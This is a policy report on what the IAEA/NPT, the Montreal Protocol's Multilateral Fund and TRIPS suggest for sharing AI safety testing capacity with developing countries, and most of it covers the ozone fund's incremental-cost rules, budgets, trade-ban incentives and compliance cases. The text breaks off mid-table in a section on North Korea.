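# What Past Technology-Sharing Treaties Suggest for Spreading AI Safety Capacity

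## What the three treaties traded, and why AI safety is compared with them

In a technology-sharing bargain, some states get technology, money or legal freedom in exchange for restraints, which are promises not to do something, such as build a weapon, make a certain chemical or copy a patented product. Since the 1950s most developing countries have entered at least three bargains of roughly this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, provided that none of the help goes into weapons. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, has a fund that pays developing countries to replace the chemicals that damage it. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on patents and other intellectual property, requires members to grant patents but lets governments override them in some cases,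 for instance to get cheaper medicines.

Artificial intelligence now poses a related problem. Companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems, and many other countries will depend on systems that nobody there can test. Could richer states share the means of testing, as they shared radiotherapy, ozone-safe refrigerants and, much less willingly, the right to make generic medicines, without also spreading the means of doing harm? The older treaties are the obvious place to look for evidence, but that evidence is hard to apply because they differ from one another almost as much as they differ from anything AI would need.

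### Who gave what

The nuclear bargain was made in two stages. Governments approved the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* in October 1956, and it took effect the following July. Article II gives the agency two tasks that are in tension: to spread the benefits of atomic energy, and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not further any military purpose. A state that wanted help with a project promised to use it peacefully and admitted inspectors, but the promise covered only that project. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and opened for signature in July 1968, extended the promise to the whole country. States that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 agreed never to acquire one. They also accepted IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that nuclear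 material does not go to weapons, on all their peaceful nuclear activity. The nuclear-armed states agreed not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All parties promised the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, with regard to the needs of developing areas.

Developing countries got different terms under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. *Article 5* of the protocol, in the text that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes, gave ten extra years to comply to any developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main ozone-depleting substances. Developing countries with these later deadlines are therefore called "Article 5 countries". In 1990 the parties met in London and set up the Multilateral Fund to help finance these countries' compliance. UNEP describes the fund as jointly run, with donors and recipients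 holding equal numbers of seats on the committee that manages it. Under *Article 10* the other parties pay for the fund on the United Nations scale of contributions, and it meets "all agreed incremental costs", which are the extra costs a country bears because it complies with the treaty. The protocol states that Article 5 countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the financing and the transfer of technology. A country that falls short because the help was inadequate can notify the treaty's secretariat, and nobody may start non-compliance procedures against it before the parties have met to consider the case.

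TRIPS is a stranger case because developing countries mostly did not ask for it. Intellectual property was a new subject for trade negotiators, who disagreed over whether it belonged in talks about goods, according to the WTO's *Intellectual property*. TRIPS became one of the agreements that governments signed at Marrakesh in April 1994 to close the Uruguay Round, an eight-year negotiation that also created the WTO. Every member had to meet minimum standards of protection, but developing countries had longer to phase them in. Many of these countries had until then exempted medicines from patents, as the Swiss campaign group Public Eye notes in *TRIPS flexibilities*. The exceptions that remained are called flexibilities. The best known is the compulsory licence, a government's permission to make or import a patented product without the owner's consent, in return for a payment. In November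 2001, ministers meeting in Doha confirmed the flexibilities and declared that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent members from taking measures to protect public health", as quoted in the MSF Access Campaign's *The Doha Declaration gives primacy to public health*.

### Three different shapes

The phrase "technology in exchange for restraint" fits the nuclear bargain best, but only loosely. Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes, so suppliers worry about misuse, which is why there are inspectors. But the broad promise never to build a bomb is in the NPT, while much of the practical help comes through another treaty, and for decades a state could get the help without making the promise. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides equipment, training and expert help, does not favour NPT members when it chooses projects, according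 to Paulo Barretto and Ana María Cetto, who both held senior posts in the department that runs it, in the IAEA Bulletin (2005). A recipient must still sign an agreement on peaceful use.

With ozone, supplying the technology is nearly the same as securing the restraint, because a factory that gets money for a new production line no longer needs the old chemical. Donors may worry about overpaying or funding a conversion that never happens, but not about a safe refrigerant reaching the wrong people. They also benefit directly, because the old chemicals thin the same ozone layer wherever they are released.

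Under TRIPS, developing countries accepted limits on copying in exchange for a wider trade deal, and the treaty's flexibilities restore part of the freedom they gave up. TRIPS involves no delivery, so a government can use that freedom only if it or a willing seller can make the product.

| | What states share | What states give up | Who pays | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA and NPT | Equipment, training, materials and expertise for peaceful nuclear uses | Nuclear weapons, for states that had none before 1967; freedom from inspection | IAEA members: voluntary contributions for technical cooperation, compulsory dues for inspections | The IAEA's board reports to the UN Security Council; it may suspend aid and call for the return of equipment |
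| Montreal Protocol and its fund | Money and technology for substitutes | Making and using ozone-depleting chemicals, on a later schedule for Article 5 countries | Countries outside the Article 5 group | Assistance, cautions, or suspension of treaty rights |
| TRIPS and its flexibilities | Legal freedom to limit patents in certain cases | Freedom to refuse patents and copy products | No common fund; a government that uses a compulsory licence pays the patent owner | Another member can bring a case under WTO dispute settlement |

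The breach column shows how much the stakes differ. *Annex V*, on UNEP's treaty pages, lists the possible responses to non-compliance with the Montreal Protocol, starting with technical and financial help. For example, Israel reported that it had consumed 4.33 tons of hydrochlorofluorocarbons in 2024 (weighted by the damage they do to ozone) against a limit of 1.6. The treaty's implementation committee noted that Israel was working on a plan to return to compliance, according to UNEP's *list of implementation committee recommendations*. Governments would not handle missing plutonium this way. No inspector looks for TRIPS breaches, and a case begins when another government complains.

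### The terms on the AI side

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it fails and whether its model safeguards hold. Model safeguards, which are different from IAEA safeguards, are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, for example by training it to refuse. Some evaluations are routine, such as checking whether a medical assistant gets doses right in Swahili, while others deliberately probe for dangerous behavior, such as by trying to coax a model into explaining how to grow a pathogen.

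AI safety capacity consists of the people, computing power, model access, tests and institutions a country would need to evaluate AI systems and respond to incidents. These parts depend on each other, since skilled staff can do little without access to the model, and access is of little use if nobody can interpret the results.

A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to give serious help with causing mass harm, for example through biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as new ones appear. Some writers also include danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) follows earlier work in using "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. Keeping the two ideas separate helps a health ministry decide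 what to test, because a model that has fallen behind the frontier keeps whatever dangerous capabilities it had.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it if they have the hardware. With hosted access, the model or test facility stays on computers run by its owner or a trusted body, and outsiders use it remotely. This difference matters for the nuclear comparison because the IAEA's board can call for the return of equipment from a state that breaks its promise, but nobody can recall a model file once thousands of people have copied it.

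### What the comparison can show

The nuclear analogy entered AI politics through proposals to control the most powerful systems. In spring 2023 three co-founders of OpenAI suggested an IAEA for "superintelligence efforts", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Less than a year later the search for a single institution had faded, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The paper expected several overlapping bodies instead. It also discussed the terms on which poorer states would get access to AI, an issue closer to the concerns of developing countries.

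They compared two templates. Global health partnerships, such as the vaccine alliance Gavi, help countries get products with few conditions, while the NPT makes access depend on restraint. They expected AI to fall between the two, with lighter conditions than the NPT's because the link from AI to a catastrophic weapon is less clear than the link from nuclear energy. Their main doubt was about leverage. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear material, so a country seeking reactors could not find a supplier with easier terms. If Western states attach strict conditions to AI and China does not, recipients can go to China. This seems right, since any bargain that relies on withholding something works only if the main holders withhold it together.

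In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied a wider set of five security arrangements: the IAEA, the US–Russian START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, and the Biological Weapons Convention. For each, they asked what it was for, what powers it had, who governed it and what happened when somebody cheated. Their firmest lesson is about verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff from 1973 to 1991. Defectors revealed it to the outside world. Inspections can also miss violations. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors confirmed the violations afterwards.

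Iran's later history also shows that the states offering the benefits can withdraw them. Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran kept to the terms for a time, as IAEA reports confirmed, and then began to abandon them. A developing country that gives something up for access to AI testing would want to know what would stop the supplier from withdrawing that access.

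Wasil and colleagues also concluded that agreements attract states by sharing benefits, and suggested that AI agreements might do the same. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. They show that the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies offer help with peaceful uses, but they do not test whether any state joined because of it. Security fears or pressure from allies could explain membership just as well. This matters because the case for an AI bargain rests on a participation condition: a state joins only if its gains from joining, minus its losses from restraint, exceed what it would get from its best alternative. Their five cases do not include the ozone fund or TRIPS. The ozone fund in particular makes that calculation easier to see, since its payments follow the cost of compliance.

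Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI, and reviewed 43 of them. The usual objections to the comparison appear throughout. AI is software and hard to detect, private firms lead its development, it changes quickly, and governments do not agree about its risks as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that most of these authors never needed the two fields to be alike. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry over AI more exactly. Some use nuclear history to make bold proposals open to discussion. Others look for warnings, most often in the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

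One of the reviewed studies, Ding (2024), examined when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex safety technology took close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. If AI testing works the same way, sharing testing methods will take more than sending a manual.

Hatz's defence is also limited because her search selected works that already considered the nuclear case worth learning from. It can show how people use the analogy, but not how often the resulting advice is good. She also reports cautions from the works she reviewed: history offers no counterfactuals, the nuclear age happened only once, and the surviving record may be biased. Adding the ozone and patent treaties gives three cases, but they are too few and too different to support a success rate.

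The treaties offer only limited lessons for AI, and failures of control carry over more easily than successes. If a method of screening requests for nuclear help let weapons-related work through, even though the agency was dealing with heavy, countable, radioactive material, that would be a strong reason to doubt the same method for software, which is harder to track. A success would be much weaker evidence about AI, because it might have depended on the material being easy to count. High costs, by contrast, may not carry over. Converting a refrigerator factory takes new machinery at every site, while a test suite costs almost nothing to copy once written, so an expensive precedent does not mean that every part of AI safety capacity would be expensive to share.

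## How the Multilateral Fund pays the extra cost of compliance

The ozone fund works in three-year cycles. An expert panel estimates how much developing countries will need to meet their targets, the treaty's members (called "parties") agree on a sum, and the richer ones pay it in. A committee then spends the money on projects that UN agencies and the World Bank carry out with governments and companies. By December 2025 the committee had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026).

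### From an estimate to a grant

The panel, usually called TEAP, has advised the parties on technology and costs since 1990. For each funding cycle it forms a task force, which this time included members from Brazil, Egypt, India, Uganda and the United States. The task force uses each country's baseline, the level of use from which the treaty measures cuts, to calculate how much the country must eliminate by its next deadline. It then multiplies that quantity by a cost per kilogram, which differs between, for example, a foam factory and the refrigerator repair trade.

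Developing countries face two overlapping sets of deadlines in 2027–2029. They must cut hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that replaced CFCs, to 2.5 percent of the baseline by January 2030. They must also begin to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced HCFCs. HFCs do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, and the parties added them to the treaty with the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Most developing countries must be 10 percent below their HFC baseline by 2029, while ten, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, need only freeze their use by 2028.

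In May 2026 the panel estimated the cost of all this at $1.282–1.755 billion. That included $451–573 million for HCFC work, $702–1,053 million for HFC work, and $129 million for national offices and running costs. More than half of the gap between the low and high totals comes from timing. The task force estimated that the HFC work would cost $2.3–2.5 billion over the nine years to 2035, and offered two schedules for spending it. The faster one moves about $270 million from the later years into the first three. A government can therefore argue for a much lower figure now without disputing the cost estimates.

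The parties negotiate the sum and can ignore the panel's range. Bargaining over membership shaped the first budget. The Multilateral Fund lists $160 million for 1991–1993, while the panel counts $240 million, because governments had promised up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined.

Donors divide the fund's contributions by the UN scale of assessments, which sets each country's share of the UN budget mainly by national income. Article 5 countries do not have to pay, so donors' shares are larger than they are at the UN. For example, if a donor's UN share were 5 percent and all donors' shares added up to 60 percent, that donor would pay 5/60, or one twelfth, of the fund's new contributions. A donor may spend up to a fifth of what it owes on compliance projects that it runs itself with a developing country.

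The Executive Committee decides what to fund. It has fourteen members, seven from Article 5 countries and seven from the rest. If they can't reach consensus, they can vote, and a proposal then needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority within each group. When all members vote, that means ten votes, including at least four from each group. Neither donors nor recipients can therefore approve a project or spending rule over the other group's opposition. This is unusual for an aid fund, because donors usually control the money they give.

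Voting is rare throughout the ozone treaty. In July 2026, when two countries wanted the same seat on the committee that reviews compliance, the treaty's executive secretary warned that a vote would be the first in its history, according to UNEP's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). The parties settled the matter without voting.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and the World Bank carry out most of the fund's projects. In the early years they mostly proposed projects for single factories. They now bring the committee plans for a whole country, and the committee signs an agreement with the government that sets yearly limits on a chemical and pays the grant in instalments. The committee holds back a tenth of the money meant for the repair trade until the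 plan's last year. Once a country has agreed to eliminate HCFCs completely, it can't claim any further money from the fund for them, and later changes to the agreement can alter its targets but not its grant.

### What counts as an extra cost

The protocol promises to meet only "agreed" incremental costs, so the committee can refuse to pay. The parties adopted a list of eligible costs in 1992. For a factory that makes or uses a controlled chemical, the list covers new or altered equipment, patents, designs and royalties, staff training, research to adapt a technology to local conditions, and higher running costs where the substitute is more expensive. It also covers the loss from closing a plant early. Outside factories, the fund can pay to collect and recycle old chemicals or to replace equipment before it wears out. Evaluators have to pick the most cost-effective option and subtract any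 savings.

In a hypothetical case, a company makes commercial refrigerators with a controlled chemical, and converting its production line will cost $1,000,000. Some of the machines are nearly worn out, and the company would have spent $300,000 replacing them even without the treaty. The new process uses less material, which saves $100,000 over the period the evaluators count. A foreign firm owns 20 percent of the company.

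| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Full cost of the conversion | $1,000,000 |
| Less spending that would have happened anyway | −$300,000 |
| Less operating savings | −$100,000 |
| Incremental cost | $600,000 |
| Less the 20 percent foreign share | −$120,000 |
| Grant | $480,000 |

The last deduction keeps the fund from subsidising the foreign firm, which can pay for its own share. The company must pay the other $520,000, though it would have spent $300,000 of that anyway and will recover $100,000 through savings.

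The committee also limits what it will pay per kilogram of chemical eliminated. In 1995 it set a separate ceiling for each kind of use, such as $1.48 for halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, and $15.21 for commercial refrigeration. If the invented factory had used 40 tonnes a year, its grant would be $12 per kilogram, which is under the ceiling. At 30 tonnes a year the grant would be $16 per kilogram, and the owner would have to accept less or find a cheaper design.

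The $300,000 is the weak point because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the treaty, and the company gains by claiming that its old machines had years of life left. If it persuaded the evaluators that the figure was $200,000, the grant would rise to $560,000. The ceilings limit such exaggeration because they do not depend on the company's claims. Cut-off dates deter companies from building plants in order to be paid for converting them. For the original chemicals, the fund pays nothing towards capacity installed after 25 July 1995.

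The ownership rule is exact for individual grants but rough for the budget, because ownership is easier to establish for one factory than for a whole country. For its national estimates, the panel takes 15 percent off manufacturing costs to allow for foreign ownership, as it did in earlier cycles. When delegates questioned this in July 2026, the task force explained that it had asked the fund's secretariat for a better figure but found the data too incomplete.

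A comparison with the carbon market suggests that calculating incremental costs is worth the trouble. HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making one of the HCFCs, and factories can destroy it cheaply. Under the Kyoto Protocol's offset scheme, factories in developing countries could sell credits for doing so. Michael Wara, a legal scholar, estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion in credits for work that cost less than €100 million, because they paid the market price of carbon regardless of the factories' costs. The Multilateral Fund now pays for HFC-23 destruction too, using the incremental-cost method. The panel's estimate for 2027–2029 includes less than $12 million for this and HFC production plans combined. The two figures cover different countries and years, and the treaty now requires the destruction, but it is hard to explain such a large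 gap without the difference in how the schemes set payments.

### Ozone offices and the cost of being small

Each participating country needs people to run the system at home, so the fund pays for a national ozone office under a budget line called institutional strengthening. The office is often only a few people in an environment ministry. They license importers, collect the figures the country must report each year, train customs officers to recognise banned chemicals and prepare the country's funding plans. The fund pays for a factory only once, but it renews the office's grant every few years for as long as the country has obligations. In 2022 the committee raised the minimum grant to $60,000 a year.

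These offices cost little compared with the factories. The panel's $129 million for 2027–2029, 7 to 10 percent of the estimated total, covers all of them, plus UNEP's advice service for governments, core staff at the other three agencies, and the committee and its secretariat. Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, argued in Kigali in November 2026 that most manufacturers had already switched and that licensing, quotas, standards and technician training are now what changes the market, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026).

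Paying by the kilogram suits countries with factories better than it suits small islands. Low-volume-consuming countries, as the treaty's members call them, use small amounts of the chemicals, mostly to service refrigerators and air conditioners made elsewhere. They still need a licensing law, a reporting system, trained customs staff and trained technicians. Suppose, again with invented figures, that setting all this up costs $200,000. That comes to 20 cents per kilogram in a country that uses 1,000 tonnes a year and $20 per kilogram in one that uses 10 tonnes. The committee already has a separate funding scale for small countries because of this problem, and the dispute is over whether the scale is high enough.

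The panel has largely agreed with the small countries. At the July 2026 working group in Bangkok, where governments prepared for the November decision, its task force confirmed that fixed costs and training would use up most of the money available to these countries, leaving little for demonstration projects or building skills. The task force acknowledged to the Maldives that its training figures did not include certification, safety standards or tools, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026). One delegate added that suppliers are reluctant to ship small orders of equipment that uses the newer refrigerants, so a small country may pay more for the same machine or wait longer for it.

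Cuba proposed that the Executive Committee include the panel's findings in its 2028 review of cost rules and commission a paper on better ways to fund small countries. UNEP recorded that every delegate who spoke supported the aim, but the European Union, Canada and the United States objected to the procedure. They argued that the panel had written its report to help governments set the three-year sum, and that nobody had asked for it as a basis for instructing the committee. Supporters answered that the review would come after the sum was settled, so the talks on the sum could not deal with it. The working group closed the item without sending the proposal on, but delegates agreed to ask the panel for a higher-cost scenario for small countries.

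Donors could also spread the fixed cost across countries. The committee has been discussing regional testing centres and centres of excellence, which would let several small countries use one laboratory. Each country would still need its own law and customs officers. Any fund that helped small states test AI systems would face the same division between what neighbours can share and what each government must provide for itself.

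### What the money bought

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The fund has completed 87 percent of its projects, at an average cost of about $420,000 per project. The phase-down of HFCs is at a much earlier stage, but their production and use in Article 5 countries began to fall in 2023, a year before the world total did, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

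It is harder to judge how much of this the fund caused. The 99.5 percent figure covers the whole world, including what rich countries did at their own expense. Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty also pushed governments to join, and substitutes became cheaper as producers gained experience. The fund's own totals rely partly on government reports, and scientists measuring the air later found undeclared CFC-11. Even so, developing countries met most of their deadlines, often for chemicals their industries were still using when they joined, and it seems unlikely that many would have done so without help.

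Early assessments of the fund were less favourable than the treaty's reputation today. Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman studied the fund in the mid-1990s and called it a "Partial Success Story" in their title. The prospect of money had helped bring large developing countries into the treaty, but projects moved slowly and governments disagreed over which costs were incremental. Much of the delay came in the start-up years, when the committee was still writing its rules. The disagreement over costs continued into 2026, with arguments about ownership deductions and cost ceilings.

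Another criticism is that the fund paid some factories to move from CFCs to HCFCs or HFCs, which the parties later decided to control as well. By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing the older chemicals and people were buying more cooling appliances. The fund now pays for another round of changes. At the time, the better alternatives were often more expensive, unsafe in some uses or not yet on sale, so waiting for them would have meant more damage to the ozone layer. But choosing the cheapest compliant option tends to mean choosing the one closest to the old technology, and here the original calculation left out part of the cost of that choice.

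Costs per kilogram have at least tended to be below the ceilings. The panel estimated that the remaining HCFC work would cost $428 million at past average costs for factory conversions, and $549 million at the committee's ceilings. The first estimate is about a fifth lower, which means that agencies and companies have not simply asked for the maximum each time.

### The argument over 2027–2029

For 2024–2026 the parties agreed on $965 million, the largest sum in the fund's history and almost twice the previous one. Donors promised much less than that in new money, because about $429 million was left over or still owed from earlier cycles, and $246 million of what had been due in 2018–2020 had been set aside for use after 2023.

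| Cycle | New contributions ($ million) | Carry-over and interest ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 439.4 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

By the Bangkok meeting it was clear that much of the $965 million would go unspent. Australia and the United States told the working group that the sum had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained of the large rollover. Donors also criticized the panel's method, and the American delegate called its scenarios "maximalist". The panel had priced cuts from each country's permitted HFC level because the parties had asked for a method that followed the treaty's targets. That level can be well above what a country actually consumes, since the treaty's HFC baseline includes an allowance for HCFC use. Canada, Japan, the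 European Union and the United States wanted the panel to start from actual consumption and to check past estimates against past spending.

Recipients replied that the panel's total was, if anything, too low, because it excluded the cost of managing old refrigerants through to disposal, digital tools for the repair trade and the staff who run national projects. The panel itself estimated that leaving out project staff and applying the 15 percent ownership deduction could together have lowered the total by about 15 percent. Countries also had to finish phasing out HCFCs and start reducing HFCs in the same three years, with higher manufacturing and transport costs than before. Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon asked for a sum that matched the panel's findings. Many delegates stressed that they needed predictable funding, since a government that passes a law in 2027 has to know whether it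 will have the money to train technicians in 2029.

There was also some argument about who should pay. Countries do not lose Article 5 status as they grow richer, and Qatar, Kuwait and China all have it. The treaty encourages these countries to contribute but does not oblige them to. In Bangkok, one delegate urged any party that could afford to contribute to do so.

The unspent money is weaker evidence of low need than donors suggested. The fund pays out only after a country has ratified the amendment, written a plan and had it approved, so delays leave money unspent even when the need is real. By October 2026 the committee had approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries, for $174.5 million in all, or an average of less than $2 million each. In April, 19 Article 5 countries had still not ratified the amendment and could not yet draw on the money for HFCs. The unspent money does support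 the narrower claim that countries cannot use funding as fast as the panel's quicker schedule assumes, and the panel conceded that it may have been too optimistic in expecting all 19 to ratify by 2029.

The panel updated its estimate for the November meeting in Kigali to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion. The parties agreed on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's official summary. That is 57 percent of the panel's low estimate, and $360 million of it is new. It is still the fund's second-largest budget in cash terms, but the new contributions are the lowest since its first three years. The secretariat called the support "adequate", but many delegates felt that it did not reflect the real needs of the next three years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

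The shortfall will probably reduce funding for HFC work. By the panel's low estimates from May, finishing the HCFC phase-out and running the offices and agencies would take $580 million, and the HCFC deadline of January 2030 is fixed. That leaves about $115 million for HFC work that the panel priced at $702 million or more. For many countries this may not matter before 2029. China and India, for example, already produce far less HFC than their first limits allow, and nearly all parties have met their first HFC targets. The difficulty will come later, when the limits tighten and demand for air conditioning has grown. The panel already expected 2030–2032 to need $1.1–1.3 billion, and any work that countries put off now will add to that.

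## How the ozone treaty made joining worthwhile and cheating visible

The fund can help only countries that have joined the treaty. At first China and India, whose use of ozone-depleting chemicals had the most room to grow, stayed out. Other governments had three ways to persuade them to join: later deadlines for developing countries, a ban on trade with outsiders, and money.

### What a government weighs

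The participation condition can be written as an inequality. A government joins if

*aid + benefit of membership − cost of restraint > best alternative*

A country that uses few ozone-depleting chemicals gets almost the same protection from the ozone layer whether it joins or not, so that protection gives it little reason to join. The benefit of joining includes only what depends on the country's own decision, such as a vote on future rules and the small difference its own cuts make.

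In a hypothetical example, one country imports its CFCs and exports refrigerators, while another makes its own CFCs for a huge home market. At today's value, membership is worth $3 million to each country, and giving up CFCs at once would cost each $20 million. Staying out is worth $5 million to each, because its factories could keep using the cheap chemical and undercut competitors that had given it up.

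| Levers in place | Value of joining | Value of staying out: importer | Value of staying out: producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −17 | 5 | 5 |
| Grace period | −7 | 5 | 5 |
| Grace period and trade ban | −7 | −4 | 2 |
| Both, plus a grant of 4 | −3 | −4 | 2 |
| Both, plus a grant of 10 | 3 | −4 | 2 |

The grace period lowers the cost of restraint, because a cost of 20 due in ten years is worth about 10 today at a 7 percent discount rate. The trade ban makes staying out much worse for the importer but only slightly worse for the producer, because the producer can supply itself and sell at home. A grant of 4 on top of the aid is enough for the importer to join, but the producer holds out until the grant covers nearly the whole cost.

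Without the trade ban, even a grant of 10 would attract neither country, because joining would be worth 3 and staying out would be worth 5. A fund that pays only incremental costs can cover a country's added cost of joining, but not the profits it would have made by staying out. The ban removes much of that profit, so the importer needs a smaller grant.

The ban also gets stronger as more countries join, because an outsider has fewer places left to trade. Suppose the importer's loss is proportional to the share of its trade that is with members. With a grant of 4, it joins once that share passes 89 percent, and with a grant of 8, it joins once the share passes 44 percent. Early members therefore need larger grants than late ones.

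### The levers in practice

A drawback of the grace period was that developing countries could increase their use of the chemicals before their own limits began, as long as they stayed under 0.3 kilograms per person. China and India together had about two billion people in 1990, so at that rate they could have used 600,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of world use in 1986. Any factories they built in the meantime would also need converting later.

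Under Article 4, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's start in January 1989, and bans on exports to non-members followed. The trade ban later covered products containing the chemicals, such as the refrigerators and car air conditioners listed in Annex D of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as amended.

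Article 4's trade ban did more than punish countries for staying out. A non-member could escape it by showing that it was meeting the treaty's limits anyway. According to a note from the Global Atmosphere Division, a government office, outsiders had until 31 March 1993 to do so, and members that had not ratified the London Amendment of 1990 would count as outsiders for the chemicals it had added. Under the later Kigali Amendment, too, members must stop trading HFCs with countries outside it from 2033.

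### Why China and India joined

The Indian and Chinese governments objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage and now wanted poorer ones to give up a cheap technology. Both sent delegations to the June 1990 meeting in London. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* lists them among 42 states that attended without belonging to the treaty. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, pressed for firm commitments on technology as well as money. The United States had resisted a new fund until shortly before the meeting, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, and the final text states that the arrangement does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems.

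After the London meeting set up the fund, China joined in 1991, according to Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026), and India joined in 1992.

That sequence is the best evidence for the view that the money made the treaty succeed. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) examines why China and India ratified, and attributes the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the guidelines for transferring substitute technology. The trade ban had been in the text since 1987, but it had not been enough to get either country to ratify in the almost three years before the fund was agreed.

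Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, gives the trade ban much more weight. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, a commentary he co-wrote, argued that the ozone treaty worked because each new member increased the pressure on the rest to join. Membership grew from 163 countries in 1997, by the OECD's count, to 198 now. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argued more generally that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. But he doubted that trade restrictions would transfer easily, since strong ones attached to a climate treaty modelled on Kyoto might lack credibility and legitimacy.

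The timing is weaker evidence against Barrett than it looks. In 1990 the ban on goods containing CFCs had not begun, and members agreed on the list of products only in 1991, so China and India may have been responding to the coming ban as well as to the money. Successful threats are also hard to study because nobody has to carry them out. Taiwan comes closest to showing the effect of the threat without the money. It could not join the treaty and got nothing from the fund, but its export industry had a lot to lose from the ban, and it phased out CFCs.

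Some statistical evidence also supports the role of trade. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries that liberalised trade tended to ratify the treaty's amendments faster. The finding doesn't cover the original decision to join, and countries that open their markets may be keener on treaties generally.

The trade ban and the money probably mattered to different countries. A small country that imported its refrigerants had little to gain by staying out of the treaty once its suppliers had joined. China and India could have supplied themselves, and the money probably decided it for them. The record doesn't show whether they would have accepted the same sum without the prospect of a trade ban.

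### What happens when a member breaks its limits

The condition has to still hold after a country joins, because a member government can also cheat quietly. The non-compliance procedure deals first with the more common problem of a government that has simply failed to do what it promised.

Detecting cheating starts with self-reporting. Every year each member tells the Ozone Secretariat how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported, and the secretariat compares these figures with the country's limits. By 31 October 2025, 194 of the 198 members had reported for 2024, according to IISD's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The other four, including Iceland, were in breach because they had not reported.

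Apparent breaches go to the Implementation Committee, which has ten members, two from each of five regional groups. The committee asks the government for an explanation and then for a plan of action with targets and deadlines. The fund's agencies can help carry out the plan. The committee can only make recommendations; the annual meeting of all the treaty's members makes the decisions. In a 1996 assessment of the procedure's first six years, David Victor found that the committee had played a central role in managing individual cases.

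Most cases are undramatic. At the November 2025 meeting, the members closed Libya's case because it had returned to its limits. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had offered a plan to get back within its HFC limits by 2035, and the members asked for a revised one. They gave Zambia and Tajikistan until March 2026 to submit plans, and invited Mali either to submit one or to ask for a correction to the figures used for its baseline.

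Governments supply the evidence of their own violations, and they have less reason to falsify it if the usual response is advice and a new timetable. The members issue formal cautions only after repeated failure to comply, and the last step is to suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

### North Korea loses its trade rights

Before November 2025 the members had never taken that last step. North Korea joined the treaty in 1995, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6* reports that the fund had approved $23.6 million to help it comply. The country exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and promised to return to them by 2023. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* compares what North Korea promised with what it later reported, in tonnes weighted by damage to ozone.

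| Year | Production promised | Production reported | Consumption promised | Consumption reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.80 | 24.81 | 58.00 | 58.03 |
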